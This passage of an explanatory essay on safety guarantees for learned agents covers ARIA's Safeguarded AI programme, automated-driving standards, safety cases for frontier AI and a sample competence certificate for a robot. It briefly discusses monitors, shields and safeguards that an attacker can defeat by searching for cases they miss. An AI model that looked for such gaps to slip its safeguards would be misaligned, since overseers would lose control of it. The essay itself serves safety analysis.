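Supporters can reply that a verifier may use a whole set of models, as the robust shield does with its intervals, and that a monitor can raise an alarm when the world fits none of them. But a wider set of models makes the system more cautious, and eventually it may not be allowed to do anything useful. An alarm helps only if there is still time to act. Lu and colleagues also note that such methods don't apply in a fully unknown environment without further assumptions.

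Dalrymple has led the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), the programme had £59 million, and nine teams were to develop quantitative safety guarantees for areas such as infrastructure and healthcare. One Oxford team planned to use model checking on automated business processes, and another planned to study learning agents that help balance the power grid.

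The programme has since changed direction. ARIA (2025) reported in November that it had stopped selecting a team for one of the programme's central parts, which the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes as the development of a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI. ARIA instead expanded its work on mathematical tools beyond its focus on controlling physical systems to include software and hardware verification and multi-agent systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* now divides the programme into tools and applications. The programme page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, and that the programme is moving on from Dalrymple's leadership.

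The new focus suits the method because a program's code largely determines what it will do, which lets a verifier model it far more accurately than a hospital or a city street. But success in these areas would not show that anyone can build an adequate model of a hospital.

According to Antena 3's *Omenirea e într-o cursă contracronometru cu AI*, Dalrymple told the *Guardian* that the science needed to guarantee that advanced systems are reliable is unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He considers controlling and reducing the harm the next best option.

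### What existing safety practice asks for

Automated driving engineers already have to justify a claim about a whole deployment without a complete model of the world. They start by limiting the claim to an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a vehicle is supposed to drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. Keeping the vehicle out of other situations removes them from the remainder in the union bound.

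This works only if the vehicle notices when it leaves the domain. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a car validated under certain assumptions about visibility and sensors. As conditions worsen, the car has to recognise that these assumptions may no longer hold and work out what that means for safety. Zou argues that a model trained to predict what usually happens doesn't give the car this ability, because the model often doesn't include its operating limits.

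Within the domain, engineers use catalogues of scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus. The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example when a camera fails to recognise a lorry. It separates known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. Developers can test the known ones individually, but for the unknown ones they have to rely more on aggregate evidence, such as long test drives. The unknown scenarios correspond to R in the union bound.

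UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, also requires evidence about particular situations, including tests in which another vehicle cuts in. It combines these tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes.

The standard UL 4600 instead requires a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. It doesn't prescribe a fixed set of tests or a pass mark. A developer may use aggregate figures, but has to explain why they support the claim and address specific hazards that might not show up in them.

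Researchers have also proposed safety cases for frontier AI models, and the evidence each one needs depends on its argument. A developer might argue that a model is unable to cause a certain kind of harm. Aggregate scores on tests of dangerous skills can support this argument if the tests bring out the model's full abilities. If the model is able to cause the harm, the developer might argue that safeguards would prevent it. That argument needs evidence about particular situations, because safeguards with a high average success rate can still fail against an attacker who searches for a case they don't handle.

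### What a certificate of competence would have to state

There is no standard certificate for a learned agent's competence in its critical states, but the methods above suggest what one would have to contain. The table shows an example for the robot at the door, hatch and ledge.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Critical states and how the developer found them | Door, hatch and ledge, from an engineer's list, a simulator search and accident records. The developer fixed the list before testing. |
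| External reference | Failure rates of the lock and hatch, measured in the building where the robot will work |
| Failure limits, with confidence | 0.001 at the door, 0.005 at the hatch and 0.02 at the ledge, each with 98.75% confidence |
| Coverage | All three listed states, with 4,380, 880 and 220 visits, and the range of histories before each visit |
| Remainder | At most 0.003, from 1,460 ordinary runs without a failure outside the listed states |
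| Runtime limits | Indoors only, at most one run in five through the hatch and one in 20 past the ledge, with a shield that blocks stepping off |
| Retesting | After any change to the robot, the building or the kinds of task, and after any failure |

Together, these figures show with 95% confidence that the robot's failure rate is at most 0.006 per run. The certificate should give each figure and the total, so that a buyer whose robot will pass the ledge more often can recalculate the total. It should also list any tests the robot failed.

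The external reference has to come from the place of use. If the developer measured the lock in a heated laboratory, the certificate doesn't cover a lock that freezes. The coverage entry includes the histories because restarting from only a few can miss failures.

The runtime limits turn some assumptions into rules that software can enforce. A scheduler can count how often the robot passes the ledge and block further trips once the count reaches the limit. The certificate also has to specify what the robot should do when it reaches a limit or meets conditions the certificate does not cover. The right response depends on the setting, since stopping is usually safe for a robot in a corridor but not for a car in the fast lane.

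Retesting may take the most resources. An update to the agent can change both how it behaves at the door and how often it gets there, so the old limits no longer apply. Repeating every test in the example would take nearly 7,000 runs. A developer who updates the agent every week would need to automate these tests or have evidence that an update leaves the agent's behaviour in the critical states unchanged.
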